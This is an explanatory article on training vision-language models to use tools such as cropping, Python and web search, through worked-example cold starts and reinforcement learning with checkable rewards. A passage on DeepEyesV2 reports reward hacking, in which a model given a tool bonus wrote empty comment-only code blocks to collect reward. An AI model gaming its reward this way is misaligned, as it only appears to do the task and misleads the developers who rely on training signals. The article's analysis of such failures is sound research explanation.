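# Training vision-language models to use tools by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

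## How does a vision-language model call a tool, and how is it trained on checkable answers?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use these models to read charts and documents, answer questions about photographs and operate software from screenshots. Since 2025 developers have also trained them to call tools in the middle of their reasoning. A tool call is part of the model's output that a program executes. The program returns an image or text, and the model continues writing with that result added to its input. The simplest tool crops a picture, while others run code, search the web or click on a screen.

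Training usually has two stages. In the first, the model imitates recorded examples of problems solved with tools. In the second, it attempts new problems, a program checks the final answers, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of output that led to correct answers more likely. The program normally does not check whether a tool call was necessary or whether the answer depended on what the tool returned, and this causes most of the difficulties in this field.

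### Why small details disappear

*HopChain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes vision-language models as visual encoders joined to large language models. The encoder turns an image into a sequence of vectors, often called visual tokens, which the language model processes alongside the text tokens. The encoder can be far smaller than the language model. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 400 million parameters in its encoder and about a trillion in total, according to its model card.

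Visual tokens require computation, so software commonly shrinks a large picture before encoding it. *OPD-V* (2026) notes that 4K and 8K images can lose relevant information at this step. Suppose a photograph 7,680 pixels wide contains a street sign 80 pixels wide. If the photograph is shrunk to 1,280 pixels wide, the sign becomes about 13 pixels wide, too small to read. Longer reasoning cannot recover the letters, because they are no longer in the model's input. But a program that still has the original file can crop a region 640 pixels wide around the sign and pass it to the model without shrinking it, which keeps the sign 80 pixels wide.

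*VisLens* (2026) tested ways of building crops for visual search and found that small crops can miss useful surroundings, while in large crops the target again takes up too little of the image.

### One tool call, step by step

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a single tool, which crops the image. The model's instructions briefly describe the tool's name, purpose and arguments in text. The main argument, [x1, y1, x2, y2], gives the top-left and bottom-right corners of a box, and an optional label names the object inside. The sample call uses the box [10, 20, 100, 200] and the label "the apple on the desk". The model then receives the question, followed by a request to think first, call the tool if needed, and then answer.

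One of their published cases asks whether a wetsuit in a beach photograph is wet. It runs like this:

1. The model receives the photograph and the question and writes some reasoning. The whole picture does not settle the matter, it writes, and the lighting could mislead.
2. It writes a tool call containing the coordinates of a box, in a fixed format that a program can recognise.
3. The program reads the four numbers, cuts that rectangle out of the original image and appends the crop to the sequence so far.
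4. The model continues from the longer sequence. Here the first box was badly placed and the crop held no useful clue, so the model wrote a second call with a box closer around the wetsuit.
5. The second crop showed dark material clinging to the body. The model combined this with reflections on the wet sand nearby and answered that the wetsuit was wet.

The loop ends when the model writes an answer or reaches a limit on tool calls, which Zheng and colleagues set at six. Nothing in the loop checks that a box is in the right place. In one of their failure cases, the model first judged an awning to be green and zoomed in to check. Its second box missed the awning and covered a blue area instead, and the model switched to a wrong answer.

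The coordinates come from the model's own ability to locate objects, without a separate detection system. Since the model is given only a text description of each tool, adding one can be as simple as editing the instructions. Zheng and colleagues added a rotation tool this way, without retraining, and accuracy rose from 80.1% to 83.6% on text-reading images they had rotated at random.

### From o3 to built-in tools

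OpenAI's o3 was the public model that prompted this line of work. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (16 April 2025) presented o3 and the smaller o4-mini as models that crop, zoom and rotate a user's images within their chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes an answer. It listed redundant tool calls among the limitations.

Systems could zoom into images before o3. Wu and Xie published a guided visual search method in 2024, and systems such as ZoomEye searched an image by a procedure that people had designed in advance. With o3, zooming became part of the model's own reasoning. OpenAI did not disclose the mechanism, and open imitations followed, including DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner, Thyme and Mini-o3. The procedures designed in advance could also work well. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, ZoomEye scores 90.6% on a visual search test and DeepEyes scores 90.1%.

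OpenAI has since retired o3 from ChatGPT, but tool use on images has become common among leading models. Developers now often publish two vision scores for one model, with and without the ability to run code. A code tool can also serve as a crop tool, because a line of Python can crop an image. Alibaba's Qwen team reports that Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, scores 65.7% on the visual reasoning test BabyVision without code and 85.6% with it. The Kimi K3 model card from July 2026 lists both scores for K3 and four competing models on chart reading and visual mathematics, and the score with Python is higher in every pair.

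### What V* and HR-Bench measure

Research on crop tools repeatedly uses two tests, V* and HR-Bench. V* measures whether a model can find and recognise small targets in crowded, high-resolution scenes. Its multiple-choice questions are about an object's attributes or the relative positions of two objects. HR-Bench measures whether a model can answer questions about fine detail in 4K and 8K images.

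*Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) describes how HR-Bench was built. The benchmark has 200 images at 8K resolution, each with one question and four options. Rotating the order of the options gives 800 items and counteracts any bias toward a particular letter. The 4K version crops each 8K image but keeps everything needed to answer the question.

| Model | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | Source |
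|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before tool training | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 | Zheng and colleagues |
| DeepEyes, 7B | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 | Zheng and colleagues |
| o3 | 95.7 | – | – | OpenAI |

More recent 7B models have improved further on HR-Bench. In *When Should a VLM Look?*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a crop-tool model from the same starting point as DeepEyes. It scores 80.2% on the 4K images and 76.4% on the 8K ones, while its V* score, 89.5%, is close to that of DeepEyes. All these gains come from the training as a whole, which changes more than how the model uses the tool.

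The best models have little room left to improve on V*. In its April 2026 launch post for Kimi K2.6, Moonshot reported scores of 98.4% for GPT-5.4, 96.9% for both Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 86.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, all with Python available. Moonshot ran the other companies' models itself. The vision results for the newer Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B don't include V*.

HR-Bench leaves more room for improvement, though its current best score is harder to determine because developers of the largest models seldom report it. In February 2026, the benchmark-tracking site Wizwand listed Gemini 3 Flash with the top score on the 4K version, 87.9%, but a stronger model may well have passed that since. The site also lists Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 71.6%, almost three points higher than Zheng and colleagues measured, so small differences between laboratories' results deserve little weight.

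Much of the remaining error comes from questions about several objects. On the 8K images, DeepEyes correctly answers 86.8% of questions about a single object and 58.5% of those about several. A crop around two distant objects has to be large, and shrinking it to fit loses the detail again. This is consistent with results in *VisLens*, where one merged crop worked best on V*, in which the relevant objects are often close together, while separate crops worked better on HR-Bench, especially at 8K.

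### Rewards that a program can check

In the first training stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate traces, which are recorded examples of solving a task with tools. Developers adjust the model's parameters to make each token of a trace more probable given the tokens before it. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned on 6,960 traces before reinforcement learning on 16,000 questions, while Zheng and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning.

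Reinforcement learning needs no recorded solution, only a question, an image and a known answer. The score comes from a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking the outcome against that known answer. Wang and colleagues write the basic form as

$$R(o,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the response } o \text{ is equivalent to the correct answer } a,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The program extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the reference answer. Numbers and option letters suit this well because it is easy to tell whether two of them match. Wang and colleagues therefore designed questions whose answer is a single number, had several people solve each one independently, and kept only those on which everyone agreed.

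Free-form answers are harder to check because "navy" and "dark blue" may both be right, but a string comparison accepts only one of them. Peng and colleagues first look for an exact match or a match with the text of an option, then send the remaining answers to GPT-4o to judge. Its judgements agreed with human labels on 99.4% of a sample of 500 answers. Even so, "verifiable" here means that another model approved the answer. Many recipes also add small rewards for correct formatting or for using a tool.

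The model earns rewards by attempting questions. One complete attempt, including its tool calls and their results, is called a rollout. The model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so rollouts on the same question differ. One may crop the right region, another may crop the wrong one, and a third may answer immediately. In reinforcement learning, "policy" means the model, considered as this set of probabilities, and a policy update changes the model's parameters to shift them. In each of 80 training iterations, Zheng and colleagues sampled 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 questions.

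### Scoring a rollout against its group

A reward of 1 says little by itself. On an easy question nearly every rollout earns it, and on a hard one it marks a rare success. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, handles this by comparing rollouts on the same question. Each rollout receives an advantage,

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

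where $r_i$ is its reward, $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation. Tokens in a rollout with a positive advantage become more likely, and tokens in a rollout with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose that three of eight rollouts are correct. The mean is $3/8=0.375$. The squared deviations average $0.375\times0.625\approx0.234$, and the square root of that is a standard deviation of about 0.484. So

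$$\hat A_{\text{correct}}=\frac{1-0.375}{0.484}\approx+1.29,\qquad \hat A_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{0-0.375}{0.484}\approx-0.77.$$

This calculation uses the standard deviation defined in *MIRL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which divides the sum of squared deviations by the group size, eight. Some implementations divide by seven, the usual correction for a sample, and get +1.21 and −0.72.

Other groups of eight give quite different values:

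| Correct rollouts | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | – | 0 |

The only success in a hard group gets a large positive advantage, and the only failure in an easy group gets a large negative one. In the last row, every rollout's reward equals the mean, whether the answers are right or wrong, so the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero. Implementations keep the denominator above zero (Peng and colleagues use a floor of 0.15), so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, even though its rollouts used computation.

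Groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong are common when questions are too easy or too hard. If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time and its rollouts are independent, only about a third of groups of eight will contain both right and wrong answers. If it answers correctly 50% of the time, more than 99% of groups will. Zheng and colleagues therefore removed training questions that the starting model always or never answered correctly.

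Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the reward's scale, which matters once rewards have several parts. If a correct answer earned 0.05 instead of 1, the three correct rollouts in the example would still get an advantage of +1.29.

### Which tokens the update changes

GRPO gives every token that the model wrote in a rollout the same advantage. For each of them the update compares the token's probability under the new parameters with its probability when the rollout was sampled,

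$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid \text{everything before } y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid \text{everything before } y_t)},$$

and raises $\rho_t$ if the advantage is positive or lowers it if the advantage is negative. Clipping limits the change that one batch can cause. With the settings of Zhang and colleagues, who use a variant of GRPO, a token in a good rollout earns no further credit once its probability has grown by 28%, and a token in a bad rollout no further penalty once its probability has fallen by 20%.

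In the wetsuit case, a correct answer would therefore raise the probability of both the useless first box and the useful second one. Zhang and colleagues point out that when an answer is wrong, the reward of 0 does not show whether the model misread the image or read it well but reasoned badly.

A rollout also contains tokens that the model never wrote, namely the crops and any text that a tool returned. Zheng and colleagues apply a loss mask to these. In effect the training objective multiplies each token's term by $m_t$, which is 1 for tokens from the model and 0 for tokens from the tool:

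$$J=\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_t m_t\,\min\!\big(\rho_t\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t)\,\hat A\big).$$

The advantage should change only the probability of tokens the model chose, so the loss masks tokens returned by a tool, such as the contents of a crop or a search result. Without the mask, a correct rollout that included a program's output would make the model more likely to write such output itself, which would train it to invent tool results. An incorrect rollout would make the tool's text less likely even when the tool had worked correctly.

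Masked tokens still affect training because they remain in the input for everything the model writes afterward. The model writes the four coordinates of a box itself, so those tokens carry the rollout's advantage. A reward for final answers can therefore train the model to crop more accurately. Zheng and colleagues tracked the overlap between the model's boxes and the target's true location during training. The overlap rose from a low level in the first 20 steps to a high one after step 45, although their reward did not score box position.

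## Why does training usually start from worked examples?

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already sometimes produces. DeepEyes could learn to crop more accurately because its starting model could already place a rough box. But if a model makes a working, useful tool call in 0.5% of its rollouts, only about 8% of groups of 16 rollouts will contain at least one such call, so there is little to strengthen. If imitating worked examples first raises the rate to 30%, more than 99% of groups will contain one.

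Most developers begin with supervised fine-tuning on worked examples of tool use, a stage called the cold start. DeepEyes skipped this stage, but when some of the same researchers tried to skip it again with a harder tool, the training failed.

### A code tool without examples

Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyesV2*, set out to build a model with a wider choice of tools. The model, from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, can write Python code, which runs in an isolated environment, and search the web. It can use Python to crop, rotate or draw on a picture, or to do arithmetic. A text search returns titles and snippets from five web pages, and an image search returns five pages with visually similar pictures.

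An initial experiment applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-VL, as in DeepEyes. Early in training the model occasionally wrote Python, but the code was often buggy or did not run. It gradually stopped writing code and eventually gave only brief reasoning and an answer. A failed script contributes nothing to the answer, while a direct guess is sometimes right, so rollouts with code probably earned less reward than their group's average and became less likely.

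Hong and colleagues then added a tool bonus, an extra reward for calling a tool. At first this led the model to write correct, runnable code. Later it wrote exactly one code block per question, usually containing only placeholder comments, which Python ignores. The bonus rewarded the presence of code, and a comment is about the easiest code to write and the least likely to cause an error. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better.

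*Reinforced Visual Perception with Tools* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the first of these problems with four other tools: object detection, zoom, edge detection and depth estimation. The model used them less and less during direct reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this happened because the model could answer many of the questions without a tool, and because processed images, such as a colour-coded depth map, look unlike the images in its earlier training. *ImagineAgent* (2026) and *VepAgent* (2026) report the same decline, but in almost identical sentences, so they add little independent confirmation. The training curves in *DeepEyesV2* are better evidence of the decline.

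### Choosing the questions and writing the traces

*DeepEyesV2* kept only questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly at most twice in eight attempts. The model then tried each remaining question eight more times with tools. Questions it could solve with tools went into reinforcement learning, and those it still could not solve went into the cold start, the initial training on worked examples.

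Training can begin with the hardest questions, using worked examples from a stronger model. If every rollout on a question fails, the model learns nothing from it through reinforcement learning, but a stronger model's trace can still show how to solve it.

The stronger models, or teachers, were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Whenever a teacher wrote a tool call, a program ran it and returned the real output before the teacher continued. Hong and colleagues kept only traces with a correct final answer and error-free code. They also added long reasoning examples in plain text, without tools. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only correct answers and correct formatting, with no bonus for using tools.

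These filters can still let a useless call through, because a teacher may recognise the answer at first glance and crop the image anyway. *OpenVisTool* (2026) measured the effect of filtering with about 42,000 traces, selected so that the answer was correct and the tool call helped produce it. Under the same training budget, results were 1.7 points lower with traces filtered only for correct answers, and 3.4 points lower with traces filtered only for useful calls. All of these variants did better than training on the same questions with the tool calls removed, so the benefit did not come just from practising on hard questions.

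Whether a call is useful also depends on who reads the result. A large teacher may be able to read a blurry crop that tells a small student nothing. Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ToolVision*, address this by having a committee of eight models, some about as small as the student, answer the question after each tool step. Let $E_t$ be the evidence collected up to step $t$, and let $s_m(E_t)$ be the score of committee member $m$ when it answers from that evidence. The value of the step is

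$$\Delta_t=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{m=1}^{8}s_m(E_t)-\frac{1}{8}\sum_{m=1}^{8}s_m(E_{t-1}).$$

If three of the eight committee members answer correctly before a crop and six do afterward, the crop scores $6/8-3/8=0.375$. The search abandons a reasoning path as soon as the committee's score falls, or after two consecutive steps without a gain. The resulting training set is small, with 4,057 examples, and includes some short direct answers so that the student does not learn to call a tool every time.

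### What each stage added in DeepEyesV2

Hong and colleagues report scores for the starting model on its own and, apparently, with the new tool instructions. Comparing the two sets of scores changes how the gains look.

| Test | Starting model, no tools | Starting model, tool set-up | After cold start | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 78.5 | 63.9 | 78.5 | 81.8 |
| CharXiv (chart reasoning) | 40.2 | 35.7 | 44.3 | 48.9 |
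| MathVista | 68.3 | 65.3 | 68.3 | 71.9 |
| MathVerse | 45.6 | 36.2 | 47.1 | 52.7 |

Giving tools to a model that could not use them well lowered its accuracy, by almost 15 points on V*. On V* and MathVista, the cold start only restored the accuracy the model had without tools. It raised accuracy above that level only on CharXiv and MathVerse. Reinforcement learning then added between three and six points on every test. Comparing the second and third columns of scores therefore makes the traces look much more valuable than comparing the cold-started model with the model without tools, which people would actually have used before.

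The mixture of traces also mattered. With only traces of perception tasks, the model scored 38.4% on MathVerse, and with only traces of reasoning tasks it scored 36.7%, hardly better than the untrained model. With the full mixture, including the long text-only examples, it scored 47.1%. Hong and colleagues conclude that better general reasoning leads to better tool use. The result is consistent with that, but text-only reasoning examples would also help on a mathematics test even if the model never used a tool.

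Coverage also matters in reinforcement learning, which can weaken a skill that its questions leave out. After the cold start, the model scored 56.8% on MMSearch, a test of questions that require web search. When the reinforcement learning questions included no search tasks, the score fell to between 52.6% and 55.0%. When they included search tasks, it rose to 63.7%.

Reinforcement learning also led the model to sometimes open web pages from within its Python code, which none of the teacher traces had shown. On TIR-Bench, whose tasks and tools were absent from both training stages, accuracy rose from 16.0% for the starting model to 18.7% after the cold start and 20.8% after reinforcement learning. These gains are small and start from a low base, but copying does not easily explain them.

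Hong and colleagues built RealX-Bench, a set of 300 questions about real-world images, to test the combined use of tools. A question may require finding a small detail, searching for information about it and reasoning over several pieces of evidence, and 24% are hard in all three ways.

| | All questions | Hard in all three ways |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with search | 22.3 | 9.7 |
| DeepEyesV2, 7B | 28.3 | 18.1 |
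| Qwen2.5-VL-32B with search | 32.0 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 46.0 | 27.8 |
| People | 70.0 | 51.4 |

The trained model scored six points higher than the same model with search tools and no training. Most of the gain was in search, with accuracy on questions with difficult searches rising from 19.9% to 28.9%. Accuracy on questions with difficult perception rose only from 17.1% to 19.5%. A larger model from the same family scored higher than the trained model without this training. The comparison dates from November 2025, so it is weak evidence of how today's best models compare with people.

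Hong and colleagues also sorted the remaining errors into three kinds. In the first, the model reasoned well but used the tool badly, for example by cropping the wrong region. In the second, it chose the wrong tool. In the third, it used the right tool but misread the result.

### How many traces are enough?

Traces are expensive when experts have to check them, but the first stage can use relatively few. After tool use declined in their first attempt, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write traces for questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered incorrectly. They kept about 1,500 traces for this first stage, the cold start, and used 20,000 questions for reinforcement learning. The 7B model's accuracy on CV-Bench, a test of counting and spatial relations, rose from 74.4% to 84.2%.

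However, a 7B model that Zhou and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning without tools reached 83.3% on the same test, so the tools and traces may have added very little at that size. The result is clearer for the 3B model, which scored 72.6% before training, 72.9% after reinforcement learning without tools, and 81.2% with the full recipe.

The strongest evidence for a small cold start comes from astronomy. Telescope surveys record the spectra of millions of objects, and software picks out candidates for rare types. Astronomers then check each candidate by eye, zooming in on parts of its spectrum. For one catalogue of a rare type of binary star, experts inspected about 170,000 candidates and confirmed 323.

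Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-o3*, trained a model to do this checking. Its only tool redraws a chosen range of wavelengths in more detail, so it works much like a crop tool. Producing the traces took several steps:

1. Astronomers wrote short guidelines on which features to look for and which other objects look similar.
2. GPT-5 received the guidelines and the correct label, and drafted a trace using the tool.
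3. One astronomer corrected the tool calls and rewrote the analysis so that the redrawn spectrum supported each claim.
4. Two more astronomers reviewed the result and sent it back until all three approved.
5. GPT-5 put the trace into a standard format, and the three astronomers voted on whether to accept it.

This gave about 1,000 traces. Reinforcement learning then needed only spectra with known labels, which are far more plentiful because existing catalogues supply them.

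Jia and colleagues measured the result with F1, a score that combines the share of flagged objects that are real with the share of real objects that the model flags. The 7B model started at 28.3. Training on the traces alone raised it to 41.6, and reinforcement learning alone raised it to 40.5. Both stages together raised it to 76.5, compared with 52.3 for o3 using the same tool. Adding the two separate gains to the starting score would give only about 54. The traces probably taught the model enough about reading spectra for its rollouts to include good inspections, which reinforcement learning could then make more common.

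In one case that Jia and colleagues describe, cutting the traces from about 1,000 to 200 lowered the 3B model's F1 on one type of star only from 80.7 to 77.8. They also tried generating traces automatically for quasars, which were not in the training data. The share of generated traces that passed an automatic quality check was 25% with no expert examples to follow, 78% with three examples, and 98% with three examples and the correct answer.

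The content of the traces can matter more than their number. *ASTER* (2026), a study of long reasoning with tools, compared cold starts on two parts of one dataset: 22,000 traces with at most one tool call each, and 4,000 traces with at least nine calls each. The smaller set led to better results after the same reinforcement learning. Models that started from short traces tended to use the tool only for a quick check, and further training did little to expand that use.

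### Teaching the subject before the tool

A cold start can work without demonstrating the tool. In *Text Before Vision*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied questions about very large satellite images, where the model has to zoom in to find a tiny target. Their training images average about 8,400 pixels on each side. They used the DeepEyes zoom tool and the same 7B starting model throughout, and tested on the XLRS-Bench benchmark.

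| Training | Average accuracy | At least one correct answer in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with zoom | 50.0 | 82.6 |
| Same, plus satellite image questions in both stages | 52.4 | 91.9 |
| Same, plus text questions on earth science in the cold start | 60.4 | 96.3 |

The largest improvement came from training on 148,777 text-only questions about earth science. Wang and colleagues generated these automatically from textbooks and research papers, and checked them against a database of facts and relationships extracted from the textbooks. Each answer included its reasoning. Without that reasoning, average accuracy dropped from 60.4% to 54.5%. When they replaced the earth science text with mathematics problems that also had worked reasoning, accuracy dropped to 47.0%, slightly below the untrained model.

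So general practice in reasoning does not account for the gain. Their explanation is that a model has a better idea of where to zoom if it knows what an image is likely to contain. That is plausible, but the same knowledge could also help the model choose an answer without finding the target, and we cannot tell these two effects apart from overall accuracy.

Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) also reports that supervised training on text alone was enough to bring out visual reasoning and tool use, and that adding visual traces designed by people made the model generalise less well. Text may have been enough because Moonshot had mixed images and text throughout the model's earlier training. A small model with weaker links between the two might not respond in the same way.

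### What imitation costs

A student model can copy a teacher's actions without having the abilities that made them work. Mao and colleagues showed this with an 8B student and traces from the much stronger Qwen3.6-plus. They gave the student a detector that can find an object by name, but the teacher usually wrote crop coordinates directly because it could locate the object itself. After ordinary imitation training, the student also wrote coordinates directly, and its crops often missed the object. Its V* score fell from 77.5% to 59.7%, even though it cropped the image for more than half of the questions. Training on the committee-filtered traces instead left the score almost unchanged, at 77.0%.

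Reinforcement learning repaired most of this damage. After the same second stage, the two versions scored 83.8% and 85.9% on V*. But the model that had copied the teacher directly still rarely used the detector to guide its crops, doing so on at most 0.5% of questions. Accuracy after the full training can therefore hide a poor cold start. The copied traces did help with counting, where the average error fell from 44.7 to 16.1 objects, probably because the model could rely on a separate counting tool to examine the image.

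Zhou and colleagues similarly attribute their model's tool preferences to the cold-start data. The model favoured object detection and depth estimation over zoom and edge detection. They had also tried tools for rotating images, highlighting regions and drawing extra lines, but the model hardly used them. They argue that the traces reflect people's ideas about which tool fits a problem, and that the model keeps these preferences during reinforcement learning.

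Imitation can also be too strict, because it favours the exact coordinates in a trace even though a box ten pixels wider might work equally well. *PACT* (2026) addresses this by training on expert traces alongside reinforcement learning and gradually reducing the weight on the expert's tool calls. The model learns the format early and is later freer to choose different arguments.

Filtering can leave another gap, because a student trained only on successful, error-free traces rarely sees what to do after a bad crop or a failed search. *UNIBROWSE* (2026), which uses Kimi K2.5 as a teacher for web research, notes that its imitation stage does not reward recovery from mistakes. Some developers deliberately put mistakes into the traces. *Pixel Reasoner*, for example, includes errors followed by corrections.

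Finally, supervised training on a narrow task can damage other abilities. As a comparison for their tool-use recipe, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B model on 13,000 spatial questions with ordinary answers instead of tool traces. Its score fell from 61.8% to 49.8% on MMStar, a general test, and from 68.1% to 59.5% on MathVista. With the full tool recipe, the scores fell only to 61.1% and 66.0%. The cold start in that recipe included general questions and short explanations of whether a tool suited the problem, and removing either lowered average accuracy by about three points.

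*ZeroVLN* (2026) reports a more extreme loss in robot navigation. A vision-language model trained to navigate by reinforcement learning alone averaged 59.2% on twelve general visual tests, compared with 59.5% before that training. Two models that had learned navigation by supervised training scored zero on all twelve. The zeros suggest that these models had stopped giving ordinary answers, but don't show how much visual knowledge they lost. Training on traces for visual questions should carry less of this risk, because those traces end in ordinary answers.

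### When can a model learn without traces?

DeepEyes, which was trained without traces, scores higher on V* than DeepEyesV2, with 85.6% against 81.8% in the comparison by Hong and colleagues. DeepEyesV2 is ahead on HR-Bench, by 2.8 points at 4K and 1.2 at 8K, and it can do many things that DeepEyes cannot. But for finding one small object, a cold start on a wide range of tools was not better than direct practice with a single tool.

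*AdaReasoner* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 7B model with and without traces on four tasks. In the planning task, the model locates objects and obstacles, works out a route and checks it. In the jigsaw task, it tries pieces in a gap until one fits. The other two tasks are questions about screens, for which the traces teach the model to focus on the right area and extract what it needs. *AdaReasoner*'s traces include wrong turns and tools that fail. The table below adds the results from *Spec-o3* and from *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026), which trained a 3B model to check and correct its own answers with tools.

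| Task | Before | Traces only | Reinforcement learning only | Both | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planning | 28.1 | 64.9 | 73.2 | 97.6 | Song and colleagues |
| Jigsaw | 45.7 | 84.2 | 72.3 | 96.6 | Song and colleagues |
| Rare stars (F1) | 28.3 | 41.6 | 40.5 | 76.5 | Jia and colleagues |
| CV-Bench, 3B model | – | 77.9 | 75.3 | 83.8 | *Think, Look, and Revise* |
| App screens (GUIChat) | 59.5 | 61.9 | 92.5 | 88.6 | Song and colleagues |
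| Web pages (WebMMU) | 67.5 | 64.6 | 88.6 | 82.3 | Song and colleagues |

On the screen tasks, training on traces alone barely helped, and reinforcement learning that started from traces produced a final model four to six points worse than reinforcement learning alone. On planning and jigsaw, traces added more than 20 points. One difference is that planning and jigsaw require longer procedures. A model can discover by chance that zooming in on a button helps, but it is much less likely to discover a working sequence of several different tools.

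The larger model could learn the task by practice, but the smaller 3B model still benefited from examples. Traces raised its final WebMMU score from 72.2% to 81.7%. In addition to rewarding correct answers, Song and colleagues gave credit for well-formed tool calls and, when the answer was wrong, partial credit for using tools well. That may have kept their models calling tools without a cold start, whereas the Qwen2.5-VL model in *DeepEyesV2* stopped calling them.

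A simple tool is not enough for reinforcement learning to work well on its own either. The tool in *Spec-o3* needs only the two ends of a wavelength range, fewer inputs than a crop box, yet reinforcement learning alone reached little more than half the final score. The difficulty was knowing which part of a spectrum matters and what it should look like. Similarly, in the satellite results, zooming without prior knowledge of the subject gained less than three points.

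The need for traces therefore seems to depend on how often the starting model already does something useful with the tool. Most models can place a rough box around an everyday object, but many small ones cannot write reliable image-processing code or interpret a stellar spectrum. The need will also change as starting models improve. *DeepEyesV2*, *Spec-o3*, *AdaReasoner* and *Text Before Vision* all began with Qwen2.5-VL, which dates from early 2025, and a newer model that already writes working code may not need the same training on traces. Before collecting any traces, developers can check how often the model uses the tool successfully by sampling a few rollouts per question with the tool available, as Hong and colleagues did to sort their questions.

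## What is the model rewarded for?

Reinforcement learning makes a model do more of whatever earned reward, whether or not its developers meant to encourage it. For tool use, the reward usually has two or three parts:

$$R = w_a R_{\text{acc}} + w_f R_{\text{format}} + w_t R_{\text{tool}}.$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ scores the final answer, $R_{\text{format}}$ scores the layout of the response, and $R_{\text{tool}}$ is the tool bonus, which some developers leave out. The developers choose the weights $w$. In this basic form, no part of the reward depends on whether a crop contained the right object.

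### Checking the answer

The simplest check is an exact match. One function in NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.environments.rewards*, part of a software library for reinforcement learning, compares the text between answer tags with the reference answer, ignoring case. Exact matching suits option letters, yes-or-no questions and single words copied from a picture, but it would reject "three" if the reference is "3".

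Scoring values read off a chart requires some tolerance, since a bar that ends at 48 may look like 47.8. ChartQA, a common test of chart reading, accepts numbers within 5% of the reference. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) instead give partial credit on charts they generated, based on the error divided by the range of the axis. On an axis from 0 to 200, a reading of 110 for a true value of 120 is off by 5% of the range. If the score is one minus that error, the reading earns 0.95, and a reading of 60 earns 0.70. GRPO can then learn from a group in which every answer is slightly wrong, because the rewards still differ, but a rough estimate earns almost as much as a precise one.

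When a question is about where an object is, the answer is a box. The usual score is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the true box and the model's box divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 100 pixels square and the model's box is the same size but 50 pixels too far right, they share 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so the score is 1/3. Boxes that do not touch score 0 however close they are. NVIDIA's library uses a variant, generalised intersection over union, which subtracts the share of empty space in the smallest rectangle around both boxes. With a gap of 50 pixels between the same two boxes the score is −0.2, and with a gap of 300 pixels it is −0.6, so a closer box scores higher even when the boxes do not touch. Dong and colleagues use a form of box overlap to reward the crops themselves, which gives credit to individual tool calls.

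A language model usually judges free-form answers. Dong and colleagues use Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge for everything except their generated charts. In their evaluations, Mao and colleagues use a judge only when a rule cannot determine whether two answers mean the same thing. A judge takes more compute than a string comparison, and training can reinforce wrong answers that the judge accepts.

A judge can also be unavailable. Relax's *DeepEyes Example*, a reimplementation of DeepEyes in the training framework Relax, retries a failed request three times and then scores the answer as wrong. Training therefore continues during an outage, but every answer is marked wrong, so the model can learn only the format from the reward.

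### Format

A checker has to find the answer before it can score it. Relax requires correctly written tags around the reasoning and the answer. If the tags are wrong, the program skips the judge, sets accuracy to 0 and subtracts 0.2, so a correct answer with a missing tag gets a lower reward than a wrong answer in the right format.

Models usually learn the format quickly. After that, the format reward is the same for nearly every rollout and cancels out of the advantage. Mao and colleagues designed their format reward so that a direct answer can earn all of it. If the format reward required a tool call, it would act as a second tool bonus.

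### How DeepEyes chose its questions

DeepEyes, which appeared in May 2025, used all three parts of the reward. Zheng and colleagues trained it on about 47,000 questions. Roughly 22,000 were visual search questions about small details in photographs, 14,000 were about scientific charts and diagrams, and 11,000 involved mathematics and other reasoning.

After the difficulty test described earlier, Zheng and colleagues rewrote the questions in open-ended form and dropped those they could not convert reliably. A blind guess among four options earns the accuracy reward a quarter of the time, so a correct open-ended answer is better evidence that the model used the image. They also removed unreadable questions and questions with wrong reference answers.

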